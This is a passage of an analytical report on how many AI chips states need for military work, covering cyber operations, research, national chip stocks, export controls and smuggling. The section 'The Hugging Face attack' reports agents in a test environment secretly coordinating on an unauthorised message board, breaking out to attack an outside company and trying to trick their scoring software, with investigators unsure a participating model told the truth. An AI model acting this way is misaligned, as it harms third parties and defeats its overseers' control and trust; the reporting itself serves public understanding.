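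Real networks are harder to attack than AISI's simulations, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. One clumsy failure could alert the defenders and spoil the other eight attempts. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders, partly for this reason. It also describes one AI model saving time and money by building on what a different model had achieved in the same system. If defenders cut the success rate to one in a thousand, an attacker would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. With Kimi K3, that would keep 40 B300s busy for two weeks, which is affordable, but few defenders would let 3,000 attempts go on without responding.

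A broad campaign is a volume task. Nine attempts on each of 10,000 networks would use 9 trillion tokens. That would take under two days with DeepSeek V4 Pro and three weeks with Kimi K3 on 1,000 B300s at 82% utilisation. A force that wanted to hit thousands of networks in the first hour of a war would need far more chips, unless it did most of the work beforehand.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, several hundred of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what was meant to be a closed environment. According to Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. A military would presumably reduce safeguards too.

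Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, all supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised message board that one agent had set up, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face to find clues about the software that scored them. Most had received impossible tasks and were looking for ways to trick that software. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

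The sequence of events suggests that the attack did not need hundreds of copies. Early on 11 July, one agent found a first weakness in Hugging Face's systems, and a second agent confirmed it. Hundreds of others then left their other work and joined in. That afternoon, a single agent got its own code running on the company's servers, which opened the way for what followed. A few agents took the decisive steps, and most of the 700 joined after the first of these. However, a group of 1,200 agents is more likely to stumble on a weakness than a group of ten, and the extra agents probably also made the attack faster.

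Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran. Their examples come from the attempts to trick the scoring software. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task because the result would help the others, whereas a lone agent would have no others to use the result. The group was also inefficient. One agent sent out about a tenth of all assignments and complained about duplicated work, and disputes sometimes broke up the cooperation. Nobody has repeated the attack with 10 or 50 agents, so the number it needed is a matter of judgement.

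Seven hundred busy agents would occupy about 110 B300s if they ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and about 1,350 if they ran Kimi K3. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of the models involved, but many states could run that many agents. The attack faded partly because many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators that the investigators identified. An attacker with more computing could have kept them running.

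### Defenders have more to cover

An attacker can choose one weak network, but a defender has to protect all of them, and the work never ends. A state would need about 1,600 B300s to keep one busy agent watching each of 10,000 networks with DeepSeek V4 Pro, or about 19,000 with Kimi K3. A state with plenty of compute could do this for its ministries, power companies and arms makers, while one with less would have to choose which networks to leave to simpler tools.

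Investigating an attack also takes a lot of computing. In the Hugging Face case, three people had six days at OpenAI to make sense of the 70,000 messages and over a thousand agent transcripts. OpenAI gave them unusually high usage limits on its models to speed up the work. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their report as calling a manual analysis in that time "completely infeasible". They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied to them. More copies would have read the transcripts faster, but the three investigators would still have had to judge whether the findings were true.

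Some defensive work, though, needs only enough copies to reach a threshold. If an agent finds a flaw in widely used software and the maker repairs it, every network that installs the repair is safer. A poor state can therefore benefit by installing repairs that others have paid for. It gains less against an enemy who keeps unknown flaws secret or targets software that only that state uses.

### Research has no natural ceiling

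The number of people available to read reports limits how many copies a headquarters can use, and the number of drones limits how many an air force can use. Research has no similar limit because there is always another problem to work on. A very large number of copies therefore seems most likely to matter in research, although research is also the task with the least evidence from war.

AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for hacking and programming tasks grows roughly in proportion to $h^{a}$, where $h$ is the time a skilled person would take and $a$ lies between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that a person could do in a minute takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. Token use was on a similar scale in Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens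 on a program that would take an engineer weeks.

If a week of engineering takes roughly a billion tokens, a year of 50 weeks takes between 15 and 50 billion, and a programme of 1,000 engineer-years takes between 15 and 50 trillion. About 100 to 320 B300s running Kimi K3 could produce that many tokens in a year. This is a long extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's narrow hacking suite takes a person 12 hours and no model has completed a year-long engineering project in any of these tests. AISI's "billions" could also mean five times as many tokens as assumed here. But if models could do such work at all, a medium-sized state could afford a good deal of it.

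AISI thinks more computing helps research most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the computing budget tenfold on a set of very hard mathematics problems, scores rose by 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. A budget more than 600 times the usual one added only 0.3 points on a test of medical advice. Drone guidance software is easy to check in a simulator, but an engine or a warhead needs test stands, materials and months of trials, and more copies don't speed those up much.

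AI research is different because its experiments also run on chips, and a better or cheaper model makes the next round of research more productive. The AI Futures Project assumes that a thousand times more researchers would speed up AI progress 25-fold. If smaller increases follow the same curve, ten times as many copies would speed it up about threefold. The side with more copies would then make nearly as much progress in one year as the other side would in three.

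The figure of 25 is the group's guess, and a rival that steals the improved model cancels much of the lead at once. But AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones do. On its hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks that one recent model could reliably do from about 40 minutes of human work to four hours. At the frontier, the same increase lengthened them from about two hours to 14. So a state with both the best model and the most chips would gain more than either advantage alone would suggest.

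### What a hundred times more chips would add

The table compares what 1,000 and 100,000 chips could do in each kind of work. The first two rows are based on H800s at DeepSeek's rates, and the others on B300s running Kimi K3, all at 82% utilisation.

| Task | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | What runs out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing for officers who read all day | 475,000 officers | 47 million officers | officers |
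| Large model watching video, one frame per second | 3,000 feeds | 300,000 feeds | drones, or cameras |
| Breaking into undefended networks, nine attempts each | 480 a day | 48,000 a day | networks worth attacking |
| Guarding networks, one busy agent each | 520 networks | 52,000 networks | chips |
| Software research | 3,000 to 10,000 engineer-years a year | 300,000 to 1 million | problems that software alone can solve |

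Drone guidance isn't in the table because data-centre chips contribute almost nothing to it once the model exists. The concentration argument doesn't apply there, or to staff work, targeting and single break-ins, where a state with 1,000 chips can already do about as much as it can use. It does apply to volume tasks that don't reach such a limit early, such as guarding thousands of networks at once, watching a whole population or running a long research programme. A state that must deliver a large cyber attack within hours also needs many chips, but one that prepares for months can do the same work with fewer.

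Research takes the longest to produce results. In a war as short as the 38 days of Epic Fury, a hundred thousand chips assigned to research after the first strike would probably have made little difference to the outcome. The chips would help through research done in the years before the war, some of which would improve the recognition software on modules like the $249 one in the V2U.

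## Which states have the chips?

About 72% of the AI computing delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries share the remaining 18%. Breaking into one poorly defended network takes so few chips that nearly any government could buy them. Far fewer countries have 100,000 chips for jobs such as guarding thousands of networks at once.

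Turning these shares into numbers of chips requires a world total. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which need over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI estimates that the stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, a rate that would have brought it to about 24 million by then.

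The table multiplies that total by each share. India's share comes from ABP Live's *How AI Is a Game of Chips and Power, Not Software*, the European Union's from NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*, and the share for Africa and Latin America from Brookings, a Washington think tank. These three shares come from different counts, so the smaller rows are accurate only to within about a factor of two.

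| Where the chips are | Share of world AI computing | H100-equivalents, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 17 million |
| China | about 10% | 2.4 million |
| European Union | under 5% | under 1.2 million |
| Africa and Latin America together | 3% | 700,000 |
| India | 1.6% | 390,000 |
| Everyone else, including Japan, South Korea, Britain, the Gulf states and Russia | about 8% | 2 million |

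The American lead has been growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter citing Epoch AI's figures, reports that the United States received 60 to 63% of new AI computing each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were slower.

An older count gave China a larger share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) listed large AI machines instead of chip deliveries, and found that the United States had about 75% of their total performance in March 2025 and China had 15%. The same data put China at about 40% in early 2022, but Pilz and colleagues weren't sure whether this was real or a result of gaps in the data. The drop from 15% to 10% may also be a result of the change in method.

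### How the estimates work

Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips it sells to each country. Epoch AI estimates total sales by dividing Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI hardware by estimated prices. It checks the result against Nvidia's statement that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. Epoch AI uses customs records and estimates of domestic production to estimate which countries have the chips. For individual data centres, it relies on satellite images, a model that infers power use from the cooling equipment, and company disclosures.

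Each of these methods has gaps. Epoch AI counts only chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and it warns that delivered chips may take time to come online. Customs records show where servers legally entered a country, but not whether smugglers then moved them elsewhere. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

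Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips have been smuggled into China in two ways, one based on allegations of diversion from the legal supply chain and the other on the resale market in China. The results largely overlap. It puts the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's computing, so any estimate of China's total depends heavily on smuggling, its least certain part.

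Estimates of the world total based on Nvidia's revenue include chips in classified data centres, but satellite surveys and lists of known machines may miss them. A Federal Reserve note (2026) uses a list of AI clusters and treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds for this kind of reason.

Some rankings are very inaccurate. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* gives the United States 39.7 million H100-equivalents and the United Arab Emirates 23.1 million. Each figure exceeds Epoch AI's world total for January 2026. The ranking gives China 400,000, fewer than Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips. It probably includes sites that companies have only announced, which would favour countries with ambitious plans.

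A total in H100-equivalents probably also overstates China's capacity for inference. According to iXBT's *Total AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year* (2026), Blackwell chips supply half of the world's arithmetic but about 73% of its capacity to run agents, as measured by Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index. If China's chips were typical of the other half, which supplies the remaining 27%, its 10% of the arithmetic would provide only about 5% of the capacity to run agents.

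The true figure could be higher, since China has many H20s, which generate text faster than their arithmetic speed suggests, and some of its smuggled chips are probably Blackwells. It could also be lower, because the other half includes Google's newest chips, and China probably has few of them. The index is a calculation, and when Epoch AI checked it on Kimi K3, GB300s reached about half the predicted speed.

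### Where chips are, who owns them and who can command them

A chip in a country may belong to a foreign company, and the country's government may have no practical way to use it. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu separate the amount of AI computing in a country from the nationality of the companies that own the data centres. Liu and Turobov (2026) make a similar distinction for the whole AI industry in *AI supply chain country report*. Swiss companies hold nine of the supply chain positions they recorded, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. They add that neither location nor company nationality proves government control.

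The difference between hosting chips and owning them matters most for America's allies. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Many of their chips are abroad. A University of Oxford study found 132 places where customers can rent AI chips from a public cloud, including 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. American companies ran 87 of these hubs, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*, so at least 61 of those 87 must be outside the United States. The European Union has more hubs than the United States but less than a tenth as much computing.

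Governments can most easily use the machines they own, but they don't own many. Private owners accounted for about 85% of the AI supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues counted in 2025. Europe's best-known public machines are Jupiter at Jülich in Germany, with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and Isambard-AI at Bristol in Britain, with about 5,400. Scientists use both for research, but in an emergency either could run far more language-model work than US forces seem to have needed on their busiest day in the Iran war.

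A government needs contracts or emergency laws to use privately owned chips. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defence orders first, and China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian property. A host government could in principle also seize a foreign company's data centre. But the site relies on the company's engineers and software, and the company might shut down the service from abroad, so a count of these chips overstates how useful they are to the host.

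### China has two to three million

Estimates of China's chip stock made in several ways are surprisingly close. Epoch AI's smuggling report implies about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria estimated about 2.8 million by adding up the chips that China had bought legally, smuggled or made and those that Chinese firms rent abroad. He is confident of this figure only to within a factor of ten.

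His colleague Nick Corvino starts from demand instead. In the ChinaTalk companion article, he estimates that all of China's inference, including chatbots, recommendation systems and surveillance, would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Because inference chips are busy only about 55% of the time, China would need about 431,000 of them. He adds 128,000 for training, for a total of about 558,000. He then assumes that only 20% of the country's chips are working at any moment, with the rest in reserve, in transit or between jobs, which raises the total to 2.8 million.

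The match between the two totals is weaker evidence than it looks, because Corvino's own range for the last step, 10 to 30%, gives a total of anywhere from 1.9 to 5.6 million. His inference figure is more useful here because it doesn't depend on that step.

China's industry ministry reported 2,185 exaflops of AI computing at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to Xinhua's *Average daily use above 140 trillion* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. An H100 chip does about a thousandth of an exaflop in 16-bit calculations, so if the ministry counts those, its total equals about 2.2 million H100s. If it counts 8-bit calculations, the total equals about 1.1 million. The ministry may also have missed smuggled chips, whose owners have reason to hide them.

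Chinese companies own less than these totals suggest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts their share at just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the world total was 15 million H100-equivalents, they owned about 800,000. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips brings this to nearly 1.5 million.

China's largest sites are also smaller than America's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, whose computing equipment draws 170 megawatts. Epoch AI puts its capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, so Colossus 2 must have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly three times the world average implied by Epoch AI's totals, so a comparison in megawatts would make it look about three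 times as strong as it is.

Small sites limit inference less than they limit training. Horinger could run tens of thousands of copies of a chat model even if Huawei's chips were much less efficient than Nvidia's.

### The Gulf, Europe, Asia and Russia

The Gulf states have announced much more than they have built. Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) describes agreements that the Trump administration announced in May 2025, including a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year to the United Arab Emirates, and more than $80 billion of AI investments involving Saudi Arabia. A Blackwell chip does more than twice the arithmetic of an H100, so a full year of imports would give the Emirates over a million H100-equivalents. If American companies own the chips, the Emirati government can't count on using them for its own forces. Epoch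 AI warns that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

Europe has substantial computing, but no single government can command it. The European Union's share of under 5% comes to perhaps a million H100-equivalents spread over 27 countries, and American cloud companies own much of it. France and Germany may each have 100,000 or more on their territory. Neither could use the other's chips without an agreement, but allies could divide inference work fairly easily because it needs no fast link between sites.

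South Korea is adding AI chips quickly. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the Korean government and to companies including Samsung and Hyundai. If all of them arrive, Korea will have well over 100,000 H100-equivalents, although its companies want most of the chips for factories and cloud services. Japan's main public AI machine, ABCI 3.0, has about 6,000 H200s, and private operators such as SoftBank have more.

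India has about 390,000 H100-equivalents, according to the table. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* (October 2026) finds that India is building AI computing faster than it can use it, and that its domestic capacity is severely underused even at subsidised prices. This finding covers the whole economy, not the armed forces specifically, but it fits the view that organisation can hold a country back even when chips don't. In a war, the Indian government could also divert idle chips without taking them from many civilian users.

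Russia seems to have few AI chips. Its fastest machine on the 2021 Top500 list, a public ranking of supercomputers, belonged to the internet company Yandex and had 1,592 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, equivalent to about 500 H100s. Western sanctions have since made buying chips harder, though Russia may have others that nobody has reported. Russian forces have still fielded some military AI, in the form of modules in their drones and missiles that need no data centre.

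### Countries with almost none

Most countries have no large AI data centre. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins surveyed which countries host AI chips that customers can rent from public clouds. An early count found such chips in only about 30 countries, and the researchers called the rest "Compute Deserts", according to TIME. A later count found 33, with Brazil the only one in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa.

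Of those 33 countries, 24 had chips suitable for training and nine had only chips suited to inference. Lacking training chips is less of a handicap for the uses covered here, because a state that has stolen or downloaded a model needs only inference to use it.

The Oxford counts leave out computers that a company, university or army keeps for itself. A country in a "desert" may therefore own several nodes, and any government that can import servers could buy one. It would have trouble buying and running thousands, because it might lack the power supply, the technicians and the permission to import that many.

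### Taking over civilian chips in wartime

Military AI in peacetime uses a tiny part of a large economy's computing, as China's token count illustrates. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years*, reports that Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, put usage at more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from 100 billion in early 2024 and 100 trillion at the end of 2025. Zhang noted that no independent data were available to check the numbers. Xinhua's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026) repeats the March figure. The 2025 total of 21.1 quadrillion averages about 58 trillion tokens a day, which is plausible for a year that ended at 100 trillion.

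China processed 140 trillion tokens a day, about 7,000 times as many as the US military's Maven users did at their peak of 20 billion a day. This compares a whole economy with the users of one military program, and neither government has explained whether its count includes cached text.

Later figures are much higher. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gives more than 500 trillion a day as of June 2026, and EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive Links China's 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth* (2026) quotes a Tencent executive who dates the same figure to July. That would be 25,000 times the Maven peak and would mean growth of more than 250% in about three months, after 40% in the previous three. Xinhua was still citing 140 trillion in August. Wider use of agents and a broader definition of what counts might each explain part of the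 jump.

If each chip processed tokens as fast as those running DeepSeek's chat service, China's 140 trillion tokens a day would use an average of about 330,000 H800s. Corvino used a different method and reached a fairly similar estimate of 237,000 H100-equivalents for all of China's inference. If the Chinese government took control of 1% of the country's inference capacity, it would have about 2,400 to 3,300 chips and could process 1.4 trillion tokens a day, 70 times the Maven peak.

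China might not have to take chips from civilians. If Corvino is right that only about 20% of the country's chips are working at any moment, more than 2 million H100-equivalents are idle, though he counts some that aren't yet installed. The industry ministry says China's computing facilities are 71.4% used. If that rate applies to the ministry's total of roughly 2.2 million H100-equivalents, more than 600,000 are still free. The two percentages probably measure different things. For example, the ministry may count chips that customers have rented, while Corvino counts only those that are calculating.

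The United States has less need to redirect chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had access to 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used about half of them to serve customers. Redirecting 1% of that half would give the Pentagon about 8,500 H100-equivalents, more than Maven's language models seem to have needed at their peak. Connecting approved chips to classified networks would still be difficult, so the redirected chips would help immediately with translation, satellite images and other work that a government is willing to do on commercial systems, but much less with top-secret targeting.

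A government that takes a large share of civilian computing also damages its own economy. Firms that use AI for customer service, programming and factory control would lose those functions while the state needed the firms to produce weapons. The damage grows with civilian use of AI, so a state with few chips might find it politically easier to redirect them in 2026 than in 2030. Chips abroad are the least dependable. NDTV reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner, but Beijing could hardly rely on these in a war with the United States.

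Redirecting chips to military use narrows the gap between the United States and China but does not close it. Based on the shares in Heim's 2025 chart, China could match American military use until that use reached roughly 16% of the American stock. The mid-2026 shares lower that to about 14%, still far above any figure published so far. Even if China matched American use, the two forces would be equal only in H100-equivalents, and China would probably still have less capacity to run agents.

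### How many AI powers are there?

A trillion-parameter open-weight model such as Kimi K2.5 fits on one node of eight H100s, so any state that can obtain such a server can run a model of that size. The number of states that could run the model falls quickly as the scale increases. The table's first count includes every state whose territory holds enough chips. The second assumes that the military can use only a tenth of the chips in its country, so it requires ten times as many.

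| Scale | States with enough chips on their territory | States where a tenth of the national stock is enough | Work that needs this scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node of eight chips | nearly all, perhaps 150 to 190 | more than 100 | a single break-in, or a few very hard problems a day |
| 1,000 chips | about 35 to 100 | about 20 to 35 | staff work, AI use like that of US forces in the Iran war, watching 3,000 drone feeds |
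| 100,000 chips | about 10 to 15 | 2 | guarding tens of thousands of networks, attacking thousands within hours |
| 1 million H100-equivalents | 2 | 1 | watching a population with a large model while also running a big research programme |

The counts in the first two rows are judgements. Eight AI chips cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which nearly any defence ministry can afford, though sanctions may force some to buy from smugglers. For 1,000 chips, the lower figure of about 35 is the 33 countries in the Oxford survey, assuming each has at least 1,000 chips, plus a few states such as Russia that have chips outside public clouds. The upper figure includes states that don't have the chips yet but could pay tens of millions of dollars for them and supply roughly 2 megawatts of power.

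If the United States, China and India hold the shares in the first table, all other countries together have about 4 million H100-equivalents, enough for at most about 40 of them to have 100,000 each. The real number is much smaller because computing tends to be concentrated in a few countries. The others with that many are probably Japan, South Korea, Britain, France, Germany, Malaysia and the two largest Gulf states, but only the United States, China and India are counted on the basis of published shares. A new site with 100,000 chips would cost nearly $8 billion at Horinger's rate.

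If a state needs a million chips, it is fairly safe to say that only the United States and China have enough. India would have to more than double its stock to join them, while the Emirates could join within a year or two if the chips in the 2025 agreement arrive. If the military can use only a tenth of the national stock, a state would need 10 million chips. Only the United States has that many, and China has about a quarter of them.

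The number of states with at least 100,000 chips depends more on how possession is defined than the number at any other threshold. It falls from perhaps a dozen to two if a military gets only a tenth of the chips on its territory, and several of the dozen would drop out if foreign-owned chips didn't count. Volume tasks also begin to favour compute-rich states at this scale. Japan and Britain might count as AI powers in a long war fought alongside the United States, if American companies kept the data centres running, but not in a dispute with the United States.

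## Can export controls and cloud rules keep chips concentrated?

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and US export law applies to those chips abroad. Washington therefore has some say over which states reach 100,000 chips, and since 2022 it has used that power mainly against China. Its controls probably can't keep a determined state from getting a few thousand chips, about as many as the language models in the Iran war seem to have needed. They are more likely to limit stocks in the hundreds of thousands and to keep a rival from getting the newest chips.

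The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs US export controls on chips. A seller needs a BIS licence to send a listed chip, or a server that contains one, to a restricted country or to a company headquartered there. The requirement also covers many chips made abroad with American technology, including those that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes for Nvidia. The main list of restricted countries, Country Group D:5, consists of 22 states under US arms embargoes, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS also blacklists particular companies and institutions on its Entity List.

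### A rule written for training

BIS decides which chips to restrict mostly by their arithmetic. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{peak trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}.$$

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. BIS's first rule, in October 2022, restricted a chip only if it had both a high TPP and fast links to other chips. Nvidia then sold China a version of the H100 with slower links, the H800. Lennart Heim told ChinaTalk that the United States lost a year because of this oversight. In October 2023, BIS removed the link-speed condition and tightened the limits on processing performance. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 is just under one of the new limits, 2,400.

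Both rules suit the aim of slowing training, which needs a great deal of arithmetic and fast links between chips. Neither limited the size or speed of a chip's memory, which matter most when a model generates text. In *Ban the H20*, a guest essay for the ChinaTalk newsletter, Somala calls this a loophole.

| | H100 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,800 | 15,800 | 2,370 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 141 GB | 96 GB |
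| Memory speed, GB per second | 3,400 | 4,800 | 4,000 |
| Fastest possible reply from Llama 3 70B at 4 bits, tokens per second | 87 | 123 | 103 |
| Chips needed to hold Kimi K2.5 at 4 bits | 8 | 4 | 6 |

(The last two rows are calculated from the rows above them. Four H200s would hold Kimi K2.5 with almost no room left for its working memory.)

The H20 has 15% of an H100's processing power by the government's measure, but it can hold a larger model and generate a single reply faster. Somala reports that when a server handles only a few requests at once, the H20 produces up to 20% more tokens per second than the H100, close to the 18% that the table implies.

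H20s do worse on a busy server, which batches many requests and so does far more arithmetic each time it reads the weights. In the LMSYS test, they generated text at 39% of the rate that DeepSeek reported for H800s. Somala grants that DeepSeek's method of compressing the cache makes arithmetic the limit again for short and medium texts, though memory is still the limit for long ones. Depending on the load, an H20 therefore generates text at somewhere between 0.4 and 1.2 times the rate of an H100.

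Somala cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024 and that most of them probably went to China. A million H20s count as 150,000 H100-equivalents, but on busy servers they would generate as much text as roughly 390,000 H100s.

### From the H20 ban to H200 sales

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip in China. It extended the requirement to any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, so the rule covered what matters for inference. In July the administration let sales resume, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

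In December 2025 Trump went further and said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 is at least as good as the H100 on every line of the table. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began to review applications one by one. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the conditions included limiting sales to China to half of what American customers bought and having a third party test the chips in the United States.

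Approvals then far exceeded deliveries. According to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, all of them H200s or a comparable AMD chip. About ten Chinese companies had clearance by May, but none had received an H200. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also described deliveries as negligible that month.

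By this time Beijing was causing much of the delay. The first H200s arrived in August under Chinese import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. In November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, while several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

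Nvidia's accounts fit the smaller number better. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the three months to 25 October. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or an average of 8,000 to 9,600 for each of the ten approved companies. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth at least $15 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

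On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China, without explaining why. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected no change in policy and that the H200 remained the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. Trump has suggested that sales of the newer Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, once better ones exist, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. At the start of December 2026, a Chinese company could get an American licence for H200s, but Nvidia wasn't shipping them to China.

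Even if China received all 600,000 H200s, it would remain far behind in running agents. On the Artificial Analysis test, one GB300 supports 57.5 agents and one H200 supports 1.4, so the 600,000 H200s would support about as many as 15,000 GB300s. Nvidia's engineers tuned the GB300 for that test, so the true gap may be smaller, but even if it is only a quarter as large, 58,000 GB300s would match the H200s. For ordinary chat the newer chips lead by much less, perhaps fourfold. A ban that covers only the newest chips therefore restricts agents much more than chatbots.

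### Smuggling

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. This is the best figure available, but the top of the estimate's range is more than five times the bottom. In 2025, investigators in Texas broke up a smuggling ring that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). In 2026, prosecutors charged three people connected with a California company with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of servers. If a server with eight chips costs $400,000, each billion dollars buys 20,000 chips.

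The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips. American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether it passed some of them to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He said Nvidia had never sold chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

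An armed force that wants 3,000 chips needs less than half a percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, and it may not have to smuggle them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with close links to the country's army obtained H200s in October 2026 despite being on the US blacklist. Four companies that the Pentagon lists as backed by the Chinese military (Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD) accounted for 272,000 of the 879,000 chips that Washington approved.

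Catching smugglers does more to limit large stocks of chips than small ones. Nvidia said at the end of November that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use software that verifies where their chips are. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*, the software covers just over 100,000 chips so far. That is at most about 1% of the world's stock. Smugglers can avoid running it, but a buyer that can't show auditors the 20,000 chips it ordered last year will find it harder to order 20,000 more.

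### Huawei's chips and the memory they need

China's own factories could make smuggling unnecessary. Somala reports that Huawei planned to make 100,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, and 300,000 of the older 910B in 2025. About 40% of the 910Cs coming off the production line worked, twice the share a year earlier. DeepSeek ran models on the 910C at 60% of an H100's speed after adapting its software.

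The 910C combines two 910B processors, so a 910B might reach 30% of an H100's inference performance. If so, all the chips in the plan would together equal about 150,000 H100s for inference. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, half the number in the plan.

Memory may be a tighter limit than processors. In December 2024 the United States restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Heim told ChinaTalk that this probably affects running models more than training them, because running them takes more memory. Huawei had stockpiled foreign memory before the restrictions. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT could make about two million stacks of this memory in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips.

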